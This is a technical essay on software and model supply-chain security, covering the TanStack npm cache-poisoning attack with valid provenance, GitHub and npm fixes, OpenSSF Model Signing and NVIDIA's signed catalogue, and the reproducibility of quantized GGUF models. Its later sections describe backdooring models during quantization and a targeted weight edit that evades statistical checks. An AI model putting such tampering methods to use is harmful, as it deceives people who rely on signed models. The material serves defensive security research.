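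After the axios theft in March, OpenAI had begun introducing software to validate the provenance of packages and a minimum age for new ones, but the two computers didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download. If so, the minimum age would have blocked it, because the packages' provenance was valid.

Other victims reported damage for months. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an intrusion that was confined to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems. In September, the security company CrowdSec disclosed that somebody had used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 of its private repositories. The token gave access through a former employee's account, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy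 of 170 Private GitHub* (2026).

### An accurate record of a compromised build

The malicious packages' attestations passed every cryptographic check. They also told the truth. SLSA confirms this for the builder, the repository and the workflow, and the rest follows from how the attack worked:

| Field | Content | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the digest of the published package | npm received exactly those bytes, malware included |
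| Builder | a machine hosted by GitHub | the malware ran on such a machine |
| Repository | `TanStack/router` | the release job belonged to this repository, although the malware came from a fork |
| Workflow | `release.yml` | this workflow was running, although its publishing step never did |
| Branch | `main` | a maintainer's genuine merge into `main` had started the run |

A user who compared these fields with the expected values, as SLSA recommends, would have found that they all matched. The comparison detects a copy built from another repository, but this attacker used the real project's release job.

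The user would have needed to know that part of the build came from a cache a stranger could write to, that the upload bypassed the publishing step, and that both runs failed. npm's provenance contains none of this. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* makes the general point that the attestation from a badly secured release workflow "just faithfully records a compromised build".

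### Build level 2 or 3?

The SLSA project responded that npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Build Level 2, after several reports of the attack stated that the packages carried valid Build Level 3 attestations. Those reports made the attack sound like a failure of the framework's highest build level.

Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. This protects against dependency confusion, but the project's developers still control the build environment, and the provenance comes from inside it. The user therefore has to trust everyone who can influence the workflow.

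Level 3 moves that trust to the build platform, which must generate or verify every provenance field where the build can't interfere. It must also isolate builds from one another. The TanStack attack violated three of the isolation rules:

| At Level 3, a build must not be able to | In the TanStack attack |
|---|---|
| insert false entries into a cache that another build uses | the size check filled the cache that the release job restored |
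| reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance | the malware took the token that authorises signing |
| influence the environment of a later build | the cached malware ran in the release job eight hours later |

SLSA is defending its own framework here, but its definition of Level 3 does require builds to be isolated. A release job that runs files from a stranger's build isn't isolated, so it doesn't meet Level 3.

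The mistake still shows a weakness in SLSA. Provenance has no field for the level, so a verifier has to infer it from the builder's identity. If professional security writers assigned the wrong level, ordinary users are unlikely to get it right.

Level 3 is also not simple to reach on GitHub. Developers have to call a shared reusable workflow instead of writing their own, as NVIDIA does for AICR's container images. Users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow. A shared workflow still wouldn't have protected TanStack if it had restored the project's ordinary cache, because the malware was in the cache. The builder has to isolate the cache as well as the signing identity.

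### Which remedies would have worked?

Critics can fairly say that provenance misled people in this case, because a valid attestation from the right repository made the malicious versions look more trustworthy than unsigned packages. SLSA accepts much of this criticism and says that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no policy applied to the resulting attestation can repair the damage. It proposes other measures, some of which would have worked better than others against the 11 May attack.

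Source attestations, which became part of SLSA in version 1.2, record how a change entered the repository, including who made it, whether the required reviews took place and whether the branch was protected. Requiring them alongside build provenance would not have protected users from the TanStack attack, because the attacker never changed the source on `main`. The two merges that started the release runs were legitimate, and their source attestations would have been in order. Source attestations are more useful against an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account and adds malicious code to the repository.

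Verification summaries have the same weakness. A verifier that checked only TanStack's provenance would have approved the packages, and every machine relying on its summary would have accepted them. A summary would have helped only if the verifier had also scanned the packages for malware or waited before approving them.

An independent rebuild would have protected users from the poisoned cache, because a rebuilder builds the same source on its own machines and publishes the result in its own repository. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces identical bytes, anyone can also compare the two versions and detect the difference. However, users have to wait for the rebuild, and on 11 May waiting alone would have been enough.

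The warning sign that was easiest to detect was that new versions appeared on npm even though tests had failed in both release runs and the workflow had skipped its publishing step. According to SLSA, an alert on this combination would have detected the attack within minutes and could have shortened the exposure by hours. A log monitor like the one NVIDIA built for AICR could raise such an alert if it recognised only successful release runs as legitimate.

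An estimate of hours saved seems optimistic, because a faster alarm could have saved at most the half hour between the first upload and an outside researcher's report at about 19:50. Much of the later delay came from npm's rule that maintainers can't withdraw a version on which other packages depend, so TanStack could only mark the versions as deprecated and ask npm's staff to remove the files. An automatic response would have achieved more, because the first run ended more than five minutes before the second set of uploads, which left time to suspend the project's permission to publish.

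An alert on failed runs also works only if the attacker is careless enough to cause a failure. TanStack says it was lucky that the malware broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the run would have looked like any other release, and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Human approval is harder to bypass. If TanStack had allowed its workflow only to stage packages on npm, the malware could still have staged its versions, because staging needs no second factor, according to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026). But it couldn't have released them without a maintainer's approval, and a maintainer would surely have questioned 84 unannounced versions from two failed runs. An attacker who hid malware in an expected release would have a better chance, since few maintainers are likely to unpack and read a finished package before approving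 it.

Some developers would rather have maintainers sign packages themselves, as Linux distributions do. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports an argument about this on the forum Hacker News. One commenter complained that for a decade npm has rejected contributions that would add such signatures, even as an option. Another replied that Linux distributions are safer because few people can publish and updates arrive late, and that compromised build machines will sign compromised packages.

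Both have a point. Malware in a release job can't use a key that never leaves a maintainer's own computer, so requiring a maintainer's signature would have stopped this attack. It would have given less protection against the axios thief, who controlled the maintainer's computer. And a maintainer who signs whatever the build service produces is vouching for a package they haven't examined. Staged publishing provides the same human check without bringing back keys that volunteers must guard for years.

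### Later attacks with valid provenance

The worm continued to spread after May, first to packages from the AntV project of China's Ant Group, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. Attackers, possibly the same ones, also kept publishing malware with genuine provenance.

The provenance of TanStack's packages contained the expected branch name, `main`. The Red Hat packages of June were easier to catch because their provenance contained an unusual one.

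In late August, an attacker published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for use with one of TanStack's libraries. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), so a provenance check would have passed them, as in the TanStack attack. 三村 (2026) reports in *TanStack Query向けnpmにサプライチェーン攻撃 10個の悪性バージョン公開、認証情報を窃取する自己増殖型ワーム* that the versions came through the project's genuine GitHub Actions workflow and contained a worm that could spread to PyPI and RubyGems as well as npm. Aikido's *Popular code generator for TanStack Query hit by supply chain worm* adds that the worm targeted every package its victim maintained.

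The campaign was still active in October, when Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported the same kind of credential-stealing malware in version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's npm library.

### What GitHub and npm changed

TanStack first removed the `pull_request_target` trigger, turned off its caches and pinned every third-party workflow component to an exact commit, according to heise online. GitHub then changed its platform at each of the three steps, though some changes reach further than others.

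The change to the cache is the most thorough. Since 26 June 2026, workflows that outsiders can trigger have been able to read the main branch's cache but not write to it, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). GitHub enforces this on its own servers, so projects needn't update anything. This restriction would have stopped the attack at its third step. In September, GitHub also added a `cache-mode` setting that lets developers restrict a workflow's access to the cache, according to Gooding's *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (2026).

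A second change concerns `actions/checkout`, the standard component for fetching code into a workflow. Version 7, which GitHub (2026) released on 18 June, by default will not fetch an outsider's pull request into a privileged workflow. GitHub planned to add the same protection to older versions on 16 July. Only projects that follow a major version, such as v6, get that update automatically. Projects that name an exact version or commit have to upgrade themselves, although InfoQ writes that the change reaches projects that had pinned an earlier release. TanStack's size check used exactly v6.0.2, so the automatic update would not have reached it.

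Security guides, including the Eclipse Foundation's, recommend pinning components to an exact commit so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, but pinning also prevents developers from receiving a security fix automatically. Version 7 doesn't stop a workflow that fetches the outsider's code with ordinary Git commands, or one started by another privileged trigger, such as a comment on an issue. Developers can also switch the protection off with an option that GitHub named `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` to make it conspicuous in reviews.

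GitHub plans to block `pull_request_target` unless a project or organisation explicitly allows it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes a trial mode that shows administrators which of their workflows the rule would block.

The third step, the theft of the token, has no comparable fix. Code inside a job that is allowed to request an OIDC token can still get one. GitHub is testing a network firewall for Actions, but InfoQ describes the preview as logging outbound connections so that teams can spot unusual destinations. The TanStack malware sent the packages to npm, the usual destination for a release job.

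By default, npm 12 blocks installation scripts and dependencies fetched directly from Git repositories. The TanStack malware relied on both to start itself, so the new defaults would have protected people who installed the packages with npm, but not those who used other installers. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days before suggesting a new version, which would have kept it from recommending any of the 84 malicious versions.

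From January 2027, npm will also stop long-lived access tokens from publishing packages directly, according to The Hacker News (2026). The tokens will only be able to stage a package for a maintainer's approval. This is a strong defence against stolen tokens, but TanStack's attacker didn't use one. GitHub presents trusted publishing as one of the two replacements for publishing directly with a token. A project that switches to trusted publishing and lets its workflow publish directly will be safe from token theft but exposed to malware in the release job.

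InfoQ observes that only the moderate changes reach everyone automatically, while staged and trusted publishing remain optional and unevenly adopted. Houwing likewise notes that many of the new protections in GitHub Actions are off by default for existing organisations.

In October, GitHub introduced a package firewall that lets large companies enforce some rules centrally. It sits between npm and a company's developers, build machines and AI coding agents. *GitHub Puts a Firewall Between npm and Your CI Runners* (Smith, 2026) lists malware detection, attestation checks and limits on package age among the firewall's controls. If the firewall had existed in May, its attestation check would have admitted the TanStack packages, because their attestations were valid, but a rule blocking packages less than a day old would have kept them out.

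## OpenSSF Model Signing and NVIDIA's model catalogue

On npm and PyPI, provenance comes from a build service. Most model weights never pass through such a service, and before 2025 their developers had no common format for signing them. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that open model hubs also gave users no indication that an upload matched the trained model.

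OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing all the files of a model together. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led its development in an OpenSSF working group. The group released version 1.0 of a signing library in April 2025 and announced the format's specification in June.

### Why a model needs its own format

A model is a directory of files, whereas a Python package usually reaches the user as one file with one digest. The directory holds the weights (often split across several files), a configuration file, the tokenizer (which converts text into numbers) and sometimes a chat template (which arranges a user's request into the form the model expects). The files can be huge. In April 2025, Hugging Face recommended splitting weights into files of about 20 GB and refused any file over 50 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency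 with Sigstore* (2025).

A publisher could sign each file separately, but the signatures wouldn't establish which files belong together. An attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration, and every signature would verify. The publisher could instead pack the directory into one archive and sign that, but users who needed a single file would have to download everything, and correcting one line of the configuration would mean redistributing tens of gigabytes.

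Red Hat also objects that verifying an archive requires loading the whole model into memory, but this isn't necessary because a hash function can read a file piece by piece. The OMS library reads 1 MB at a time.

With OMS, the publisher signs a list of the model's files and their digests, so one signature covers the whole set. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing leaves the model files unchanged and works with any model format, and the signature can move with the model between hubs.

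### One signature over three files

Suppose the company behind Earshot signs its speech-recognition model, which consists of a chat template, a configuration file and the weights. The statement would look like this, with fictional digests cut short:

```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "earshot-model",
    "digest": {"sha256": "71c0e5..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "https://model_signing/signature/v1.0",
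  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes", ".github",
                       ".gitignore", "model.sig"]
    },
    "resources": [
      {"name": "chat_template.jinja", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "a94f02..."},
      {"name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "5be817..."},
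      {"name": "model.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "c26d9b..."}
    ]
  }
}
```

The `resources` field lists the digest of each file. The subject contains the root digest, which the library computes from the others:

```
root = H(a94f02..., 5be817..., c26d9b...)
```

The `serialization` field records how the signer hashed the directory, so that the verifier can do it the same way.

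The developers also tried listing every file as a separate subject. Maruseac (2024) warned in the code change that introduced this layout, *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, that a verifier checking one subject at a time could miss changes. A general in-toto verifier would find the genuine weights in the list and accept them, without detecting that somebody had replaced the template next to them.

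A single root digest avoids this trap, although the library's introduction, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still describes the subjects as a list of files. The root digest also lets other attestations refer to the whole model concisely. But a general in-toto tool can't compute it from the files, so users need software that supports OMS.

The library puts the statement in a DSSE envelope and signs the PAE string, as the build service did for the Earshot package. It then writes the envelope to a Sigstore bundle, together with whatever the verifier needs to check the signature.

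Now suppose an attacker who controls a mirror changes one byte of the chat template. The verifier would find these digests:

| | Signed | Recomputed from the download |
|---|---|---|
| `chat_template.jinja` | `a94f02...` | `e13b7c...` |
| `config.json` | `5be817...` | `5be817...` |
| `model.safetensors` | `c26d9b...` | `c26d9b...` |
| Root digest | `71c0e5...` | `08d4f6...` |

The signature is still valid, because the attacker hasn't changed the bundle. Verification fails at the next step, when the library compares the digests. Since version 1.1.0, the library's error message has given details of the mismatch, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

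If the attacker writes the new digests into the statement, the signature no longer matches. The attacker could also discard the company's signature and sign the altered model with their own account. The new signature would pass every check except the comparison with the expected identity.

When the company changes the template itself, it has to sign again, but users only need to download the new template and the new signature. They still have to hash all the files to verify the model. Hashing is the slowest part of the process and takes longer for larger models. To speed it up, the library can divide files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel, as Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* describes. Each piece then needs its own entry in the statement, so a 131 GB model would have more than 130 entries. The library also supports BLAKE3, a newer hash function that works in parallel without dividing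 files this way.

### Files outside the signature

By default, the library skips files that belong to Git, the version-control system. It also refuses directories that contain symbolic links (files that point to other files) unless the user allows them. Publishers can exclude more files, such as a README they expect to edit later.

Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the publisher excluded, and the verifier skips them automatically. An attacker can't add files to this list without invalidating the signature. But the user accepts the publisher's exclusions, probably without looking at them. If the company had excluded `chat_template.jinja`, an attacker could rewrite the template and verification would still succeed.

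*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) argues that developers routinely verify model weights but give only weak protection to the templates and wrapper code that shape a model's behaviour. OMS protects a template inside the model's directory unless the publisher excludes it. Wrapper code from elsewhere needs its own signature.

Verification also fails if files were added after signing, unless the user sets `--ignore_unsigned_files`. NVIDIA also signs agent skills with OMS, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* defends the strict behaviour by arguing that users need to know when a directory differs from the signed release. The option is convenient when a company stores its own notes beside a model, but it would also let an attacker add a chat template to a model published without one, and some programs might load the template.

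### Keyless, certificate or bare key

OMS leaves the choice of signing method to the publisher:

| | Sigstore keyless | Certificate chain | Bare key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer guards | an account or a workflow | a private key, usually for years | a private key, usually for years |
| What the bundle adds | certificate, log entry and proof | certificates | the public key or its digest |
| What the user must already know | identity and identity provider | a trusted certificate | the public key |
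| Log entry | yes | no | no |

The library signs with Sigstore by default. Verification has no default method because, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*, there is no sensible one. Whichever method they use, users have to decide whom they trust before they can verify anything.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing for every training pipeline, partly because, it says, the log would prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. This claim is too strong, because the log can only reveal such a release, and only to somebody watching the log.

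A certificate chain suits a company that already runs a certificate authority. The company has to protect the signing key for as long as the certificate is valid, but the library supports hardware devices that sign without releasing the key. If someone steals or misuses the key, the company has no log to search for the forged signatures.

A bare key is the simplest option to set up, but the bundle contains no certificate tying the key to a name, so users have to get the public key through a channel they trust. This was also one of the problems with PGP. The method makes most sense inside one organisation, where the same people control signing and verification.

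The library also works with private Sigstore instances. It uses the same bundle format for every signing method, so a file called `model.sigstore` may have been signed without Sigstore's certificate authority or log.

The library has also had a serious verification bug. In version 1.0, when a signature failed verification, the command-line program went on to print that verification had passed and returned a success exit code. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

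### Signed models in NGC

NGC is NVIDIA's catalogue of models, containers and other software for its chips. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, making NGC the first major model hub to do so, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA began signing models before version 1.0 of the model-signing library was released. Version 1.0.1 had to restore support for older, experimental signatures already in production use, including their bugs. NVIDIA's signatures were probably among these.

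NVIDIA signs AICR with Sigstore's keyless method, but for NGC it uses a certificate. A user verifies a model in four steps:

1. Install the `model-signing` library from PyPI. NVIDIA advises comparing the package's digest with an expected value, in case of a lookalike.
2. Download the model and its signature with NGC's command-line program.
3. Download NVIDIA's public certificate from NGC.
4. Run `model_signing verify` on the model's directory with the signature and the certificate.

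The third step is the weak one, because the certificate comes from the same service as the model. An attacker in full control of NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check would pass. Users can guard against this by keeping a copy of the certificate from an earlier download, or by comparing its fingerprint with one obtained elsewhere. The signature is more useful for checking copies of the model stored outside NGC.

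Many customers don't handle the model files themselves because they run NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made containers for serving models, which download the weights automatically. NIM compares the files with checksums but doesn't verify the signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how customers can verify it by hand. They find the 64-character identifier of the configuration they are running, look it up in a file inside the container to learn the catalogue version, then download that version and its signature and run the check. This verifies the new download, not the copy that the container loads.

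NVIDIA's guides give no figures for how many users verify signatures. The number is probably small, because the check is optional and takes several commands. Most people presumably rely on the "Signed" badge on the model's page, which means trusting NGC's website rather than the signature.

The badge also doesn't show who trained the model. NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. The signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, so the user depends on NVIDIA having obtained the right weights from Meta. A signature from Meta might not cover every version. NVIDIA's verification guide uses a copy of Llama 3.1 70B labelled `bf16-tool-calling-fix`, which suggests that NVIDIA changed something, and Meta's signature on the original files wouldn't match altered ones.

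### Hugging Face, Kaggle and the open-weight developers

When the library came out, its developers hoped to build it into Hugging Face and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science. A hub could then check each model's signature on upload, or sign the model if the publisher hadn't.

Hugging Face still had no such feature by December 2025, according to ralphbean's proposal on the project's issue tracker, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. The project's roadmap included working with Hugging Face to create one. Publishers can upload an OMS signature there as an ordinary file, but downloaders have to know what it is and check it themselves. HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that Google was prototyping model signing, which is well short of a service that Kaggle's users could rely on.

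IBM signs its open-weight Granite models with Sigstore, through its own identity provider. Users check for the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. An April 2026 version of IBM's *Signature verification* still called the feature experimental and warned that it might change in ways that break existing uses. The identity is an account, not a workflow, so the certificate ties the model to IBM but does not show which pipeline produced it.

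Red Hat, which belongs to IBM, lets users verify its copies of Granite with Cosign and the keys it uses for its other products. It has also turned the OMS library into a supported product for signing models with a private Sigstore instance. *RHSA-2026:8437* (2026) announced the general release in April, and *RHSA-2026:37283* (2026) announced version 1.0.2 in July.

Less is documented about the other large developers of open-weight models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), which announced the specification, acknowledges contributors at Meta and Microsoft but doesn't report that either company signs its own releases. It doesn't mention Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers. So the documented adoption is mostly by companies that sell AI infrastructure to businesses. OMS has yet to reach the main public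 hub, where most people get their models.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the fullest advice on when to sign and verify. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends OMS over the alternatives, including COSE and the Notary project's format. The recommendation isn't independent, since several OMS developers also worked on the guidance.

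CoSAI treats every attestation as a claim by an identified party. Users first decide whose claims they trust, then check the signature, and only then rely on the content. It distinguishes three kinds of claim:

- An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. This is what an OMS signature provides.
- A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model.
- A property claim can cover anything else, such as the model's score on a benchmark.

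Producers should sign as soon as training ends and again on publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. Anyone who changes the model, for example by fine-tuning or quantization, has to sign the result as a new artifact. Users should verify the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it into memory. Hubs should also check signatures when models are uploaded and can reject uploads that contain unlisted files.

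A user's policy can include rules unrelated to signatures. CoSAI gives the example of banning models stored as pickle files, which can run code when a program opens them.

CoSAI also sets out three maturity levels. At the first level, the producer signs the model as a set of opaque files. At the second, signatures link the model to its inputs, such as a base model. At the third, detailed attestations describe how the producer developed the model, and software checks them against policy. CoSAI presents NGC as its case study without assigning it a level, but an OMS signature alone fits the first level.

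Signing eliminates the risk that a malicious distributor alters a model only for users who check the producer's signature against an identity they already know. CoSAI exaggerates when it says that signing "completely" eliminates this risk. NVIDIA both distributes and signs its copies of Llama, so its signature doesn't protect users against changes made by the distributor.

CoSAI also says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability. A signature could clear a producer if somebody else altered the model, but if the signed model itself caused the harm, the signature would be evidence against the producer.

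CoSAI also says that separate digests should let users verify only the files they use, which helps when a hub offers the same weights in several formats. The signing format allows this, but the standard command expects the complete set of files. When Red Hat deleted `config.json` from a signed copy of Granite, verification failed.

### A base for further claims

A valid OMS signature contains no information about training data. It doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) or whether anyone tested it for safety. In its launch post, Google (2025) says its guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

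The project responds that OMS is a first step and that other claims can build on it. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as the training data's sources, the hardware used and compliance with regulations. The project also aims to sign datasets. Other groups have made more ambitious proposals to sign records of the training run itself.

The developers haven't agreed on where these details should go. Maruseac and colleagues would include them in the OMS signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that OMS should cover only the files' integrity, and that every other claim should be a separate attestation about the same root digest.

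For example, when a model passes through a large company, the developer signs it and adds provenance. The company's security team checks both and attaches a verification summary. The quality team then adds its test results, and the production server checks for both teams' attestations before it serves the model. If the developer's signature covered the file that collects these attestations, adding the security team's summary would invalidate the signature. If it covered the developer's provenance as a separate file, the company couldn't discard the provenance without invalidating the signature.

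Separate attestations avoid both problems and let each party sign only what it knows, but someone can delete one unnoticed. ralphbean proposes that users require the attestations they need, each from a named signer. This follows in-toto's monotonic principle, because withholding an attestation can then only cause the model to be rejected.

For models in container-based registries, ralphbean recommends attaching attestations to the model rather than storing them inside it, so that the model's digest stays the same as attestations accumulate. Red Hat's securesign project has extended the library to support these registries. According to securesign's *Model Transparency*, its version can sign a model in the registry directly and check that a local copy matches.

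These additions are still claims, however the developers arrange them. A signature on a list of training datasets, like one on a software bill of materials, doesn't show that the list is complete. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is for users to trust the signer less afterwards. That protects them from the company's next model but not from the one they have already installed.

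## Whether the model that runs is the model that was signed

Google presented the OMS library as a way for users to verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. The library checks a directory of files at one moment, and a lot can change before the model answers. People who run models on their own computers usually use compressed copies that someone else made. A company's inference server may load the weights without checking any signature, and customers of a hosted model never receive the files.

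### Can anyone rebuild a quantized model?

Developers usually release a language model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization can cut this to about 4 bits per weight, which lets a fairly large model run on an ordinary computer. llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models, stores them in the GGUF format. Someone other than the developer usually makes the GGUF file, and the file's digest doesn't match anything the developer signed.

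Users wouldn't have to trust that person if somebody else could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked how many publishers disclose enough to make this possible. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluded two that contained no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the other 198. They looked for four things:

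- the full-precision weights
- the version of the program that quantized them
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantizing program

None of the 198 repositories provided all four. The weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of them, but only 19 model descriptions listed the llama.cpp version. None listed the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting that mattered.

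The zero is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its own metadata. The audit also measured only disclosure. Rebuilding a file may still be possible when settings are missing, because a determined verifier can guess them and check whether the result matches.

Liu and Tsai tried this with four of the repositories, all from one publisher who had released the full-precision weights, the calibration files and the llama.cpp versions. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion. For each model, they rebuilt a 4-bit and an 8-bit file on an x86 machine (the processor family of most PCs and servers) and on an arm64 Apple computer. They compared the weights but not the metadata, where llama.cpp records local file paths.

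| Information used | Exact matches on x86 | Exact matches on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| what the model's description discloses | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| the same, plus the quantization recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| the same, plus the right floating-point setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe specifies the precision of each tensor, an array of weights in the model. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests llama.cpp's standard 4-bit recipe, but this publisher had kept some tensors at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8. A verifier can copy these choices from the published file's header. Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 published versions of the smallest model on x86. None matched when they used only the label, but all 23 did when they used the publisher's recipe.

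None of the six builds that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the publisher's 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release, which adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. On arm64, two 8-bit files also differed in a single tensor, because the two processor types store different codes for blocks of zeros. This difference wouldn't change the model's behavior, but it does change the digests.

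These four repositories are favourable cases because their publisher discloses more than most. An IBM Granite model gave the same result (263 of its 363 tensors matched without the recipe, and all 363 matched with it), but the same publisher had quantized it too.

A verifier can't recreate the calibration file exactly, even from the same sample text, so the publisher has to supply the original. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate it, none of the 186 entries was identical, although they typically differed by only about 0.005%. Quantizing with their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

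### Why a compiler setting changes the weights

llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks. For each block it stores a scale, and for each weight a short whole number called a code. In the simplest case, the program that runs the model recovers each weight as

```
weight ≈ scale × code
```

Suppose a weight is 0.37. With a scale of 0.050, the nearest code is 7, which gives 0.350. With a scale of 0.048, the nearest code is 8, which gives 0.384. The quantizer tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error over the block.

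Calculating that error involves many sums of the form *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors can do the multiplication and addition in one step and round once. Others do them separately and round twice. Here is the difference on an imaginary computer that keeps three significant digits:

```
Two steps:  1.23 × 4.56 = 5.61 (rounded)    5.61 − 5.60 = 0.0100
One step:   1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 = 0.00880
```

In compilers, the one-step version is called floating-point contraction. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the arm64 compiler used it by default, while the standard x86 build of recent llama.cpp releases didn't. Real computers keep far more digits, so the difference is tiny. But when two scales are almost equally good, it can change which one the quantizer chooses, and therefore the codes it writes for that block.

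On a single machine, the quantizer produced the same file every time. Between the two machines, the default builds produced different files for three of the four formats that Liu and Tsai tested. Turning contraction off made the files match for all four. This had no measurable effect on the model's quality. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.750 instead of 10.744. A contributor has proposed making this setting the default in llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

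To make builds reproducible, software projects often have to remove timestamps and file paths that differ between machines. That doesn't work here because the weights themselves differ, so the publisher has to either use a setting that gives the same result everywhere or record the environment.

### What the quantizer should sign

A publisher's signature on the finished GGUF file doesn't prove that the file was made from the weights the developer signed. A dishonest publisher could insert a backdoor during quantization and sign the result, and the signature would still be valid. To connect the file to the developer's weights, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare digests.

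Liu and Tsai therefore want the quantizer to sign a manifest of everything that went into the file:

- the digest of the full-precision weights
- the recipe for each tensor
- the exact calibration file
- the build environment, including the floating-point setting
- the parts that aren't weights, such as the tokenizer and chat template

Independent parties would rebuild the file and publish signed results in a transparency log. Ordinary users would look up those results instead of rebuilding the file themselves. As with independent rebuilds of packages, they would have to wait for a rebuilder to finish and rely on at least one rebuilder being honest.

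The existing SLSA provenance format could list the calibration file under `resolvedDependencies` and the build settings among its parameters. But Liu and Tsai found no signing or attestation specification that requires both, so a publisher can follow current standards and still omit information needed to rebuild the model.

Accepting a rebuild that is nearly identical can let tampering through. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where honest builds from two machines differed in 0.22% of the weights. Their statistical check could detect random tampering only above a certain level, because smaller amounts looked like ordinary variation between machines. An attacker could make about two million small, scattered changes without exceeding that level.

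A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly adjusting the numbers that represent a single word. None of their statistical checks detected the change, but an exact comparison would have.

Rebuilding only a random sample of the file is also weak against small attacks. If an attacker alters *m* of a file's *N* blocks and the verifier rebuilds *k* of them at random, the chance of catching the attack is at least

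```
1 − e^(−km/N)
```

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker alters 100 of them, the verifier has to rebuild about 800,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those. The fewer blocks the attacker alters, the more the verifier has to rebuild for the same chance, up to nearly all of them.

Rebuilding a quantized model exactly verifies the conversion but doesn't show that the inputs were safe. "Mind the Gap", which Liu and Tsai cite, describes an attack in which the attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. Someone who quantizes these weights honestly still produces the harmful model, and an honest rebuilder reproduces it exactly. A publisher can also choose a malicious calibration file. The manifest would show which file the publisher used, but not whether it was harmless.

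The "full-precision weights" in these tests were the publisher's own 16-bit GGUF files, which were themselves converted from the developer's release, so that earlier conversion also needs checking. Liu and Tsai reproduced it exactly for the one repository they tried. They didn't test quantization methods that run on GPUs, where results may vary more. They suggest hardware attestation when nobody can repeat the conversion.

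### Where a server can check the signature

Companies that run their own models often use Kubernetes, with a platform such as KServe to start the inference servers. Kubernetes starts each server from a written description, and tools like Kyverno can reject the description if it names an unsigned container. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that the model often isn't in the container. After Kubernetes has accepted the server, a KServe component called the storage initializer downloads the weights from a storage bucket or from Hugging Face. Kyverno doesn't check the weights, and somebody could replace them between its decision and the download.

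Kliukovkin compares four ways for KServe to obtain a model, though KServe's developers were still reviewing the one in which KServe unpacks a container image itself:

| Where the model comes from | What downloads it | Does the machine keep a copy? | Where a signature check works |
|---|---|---|---|
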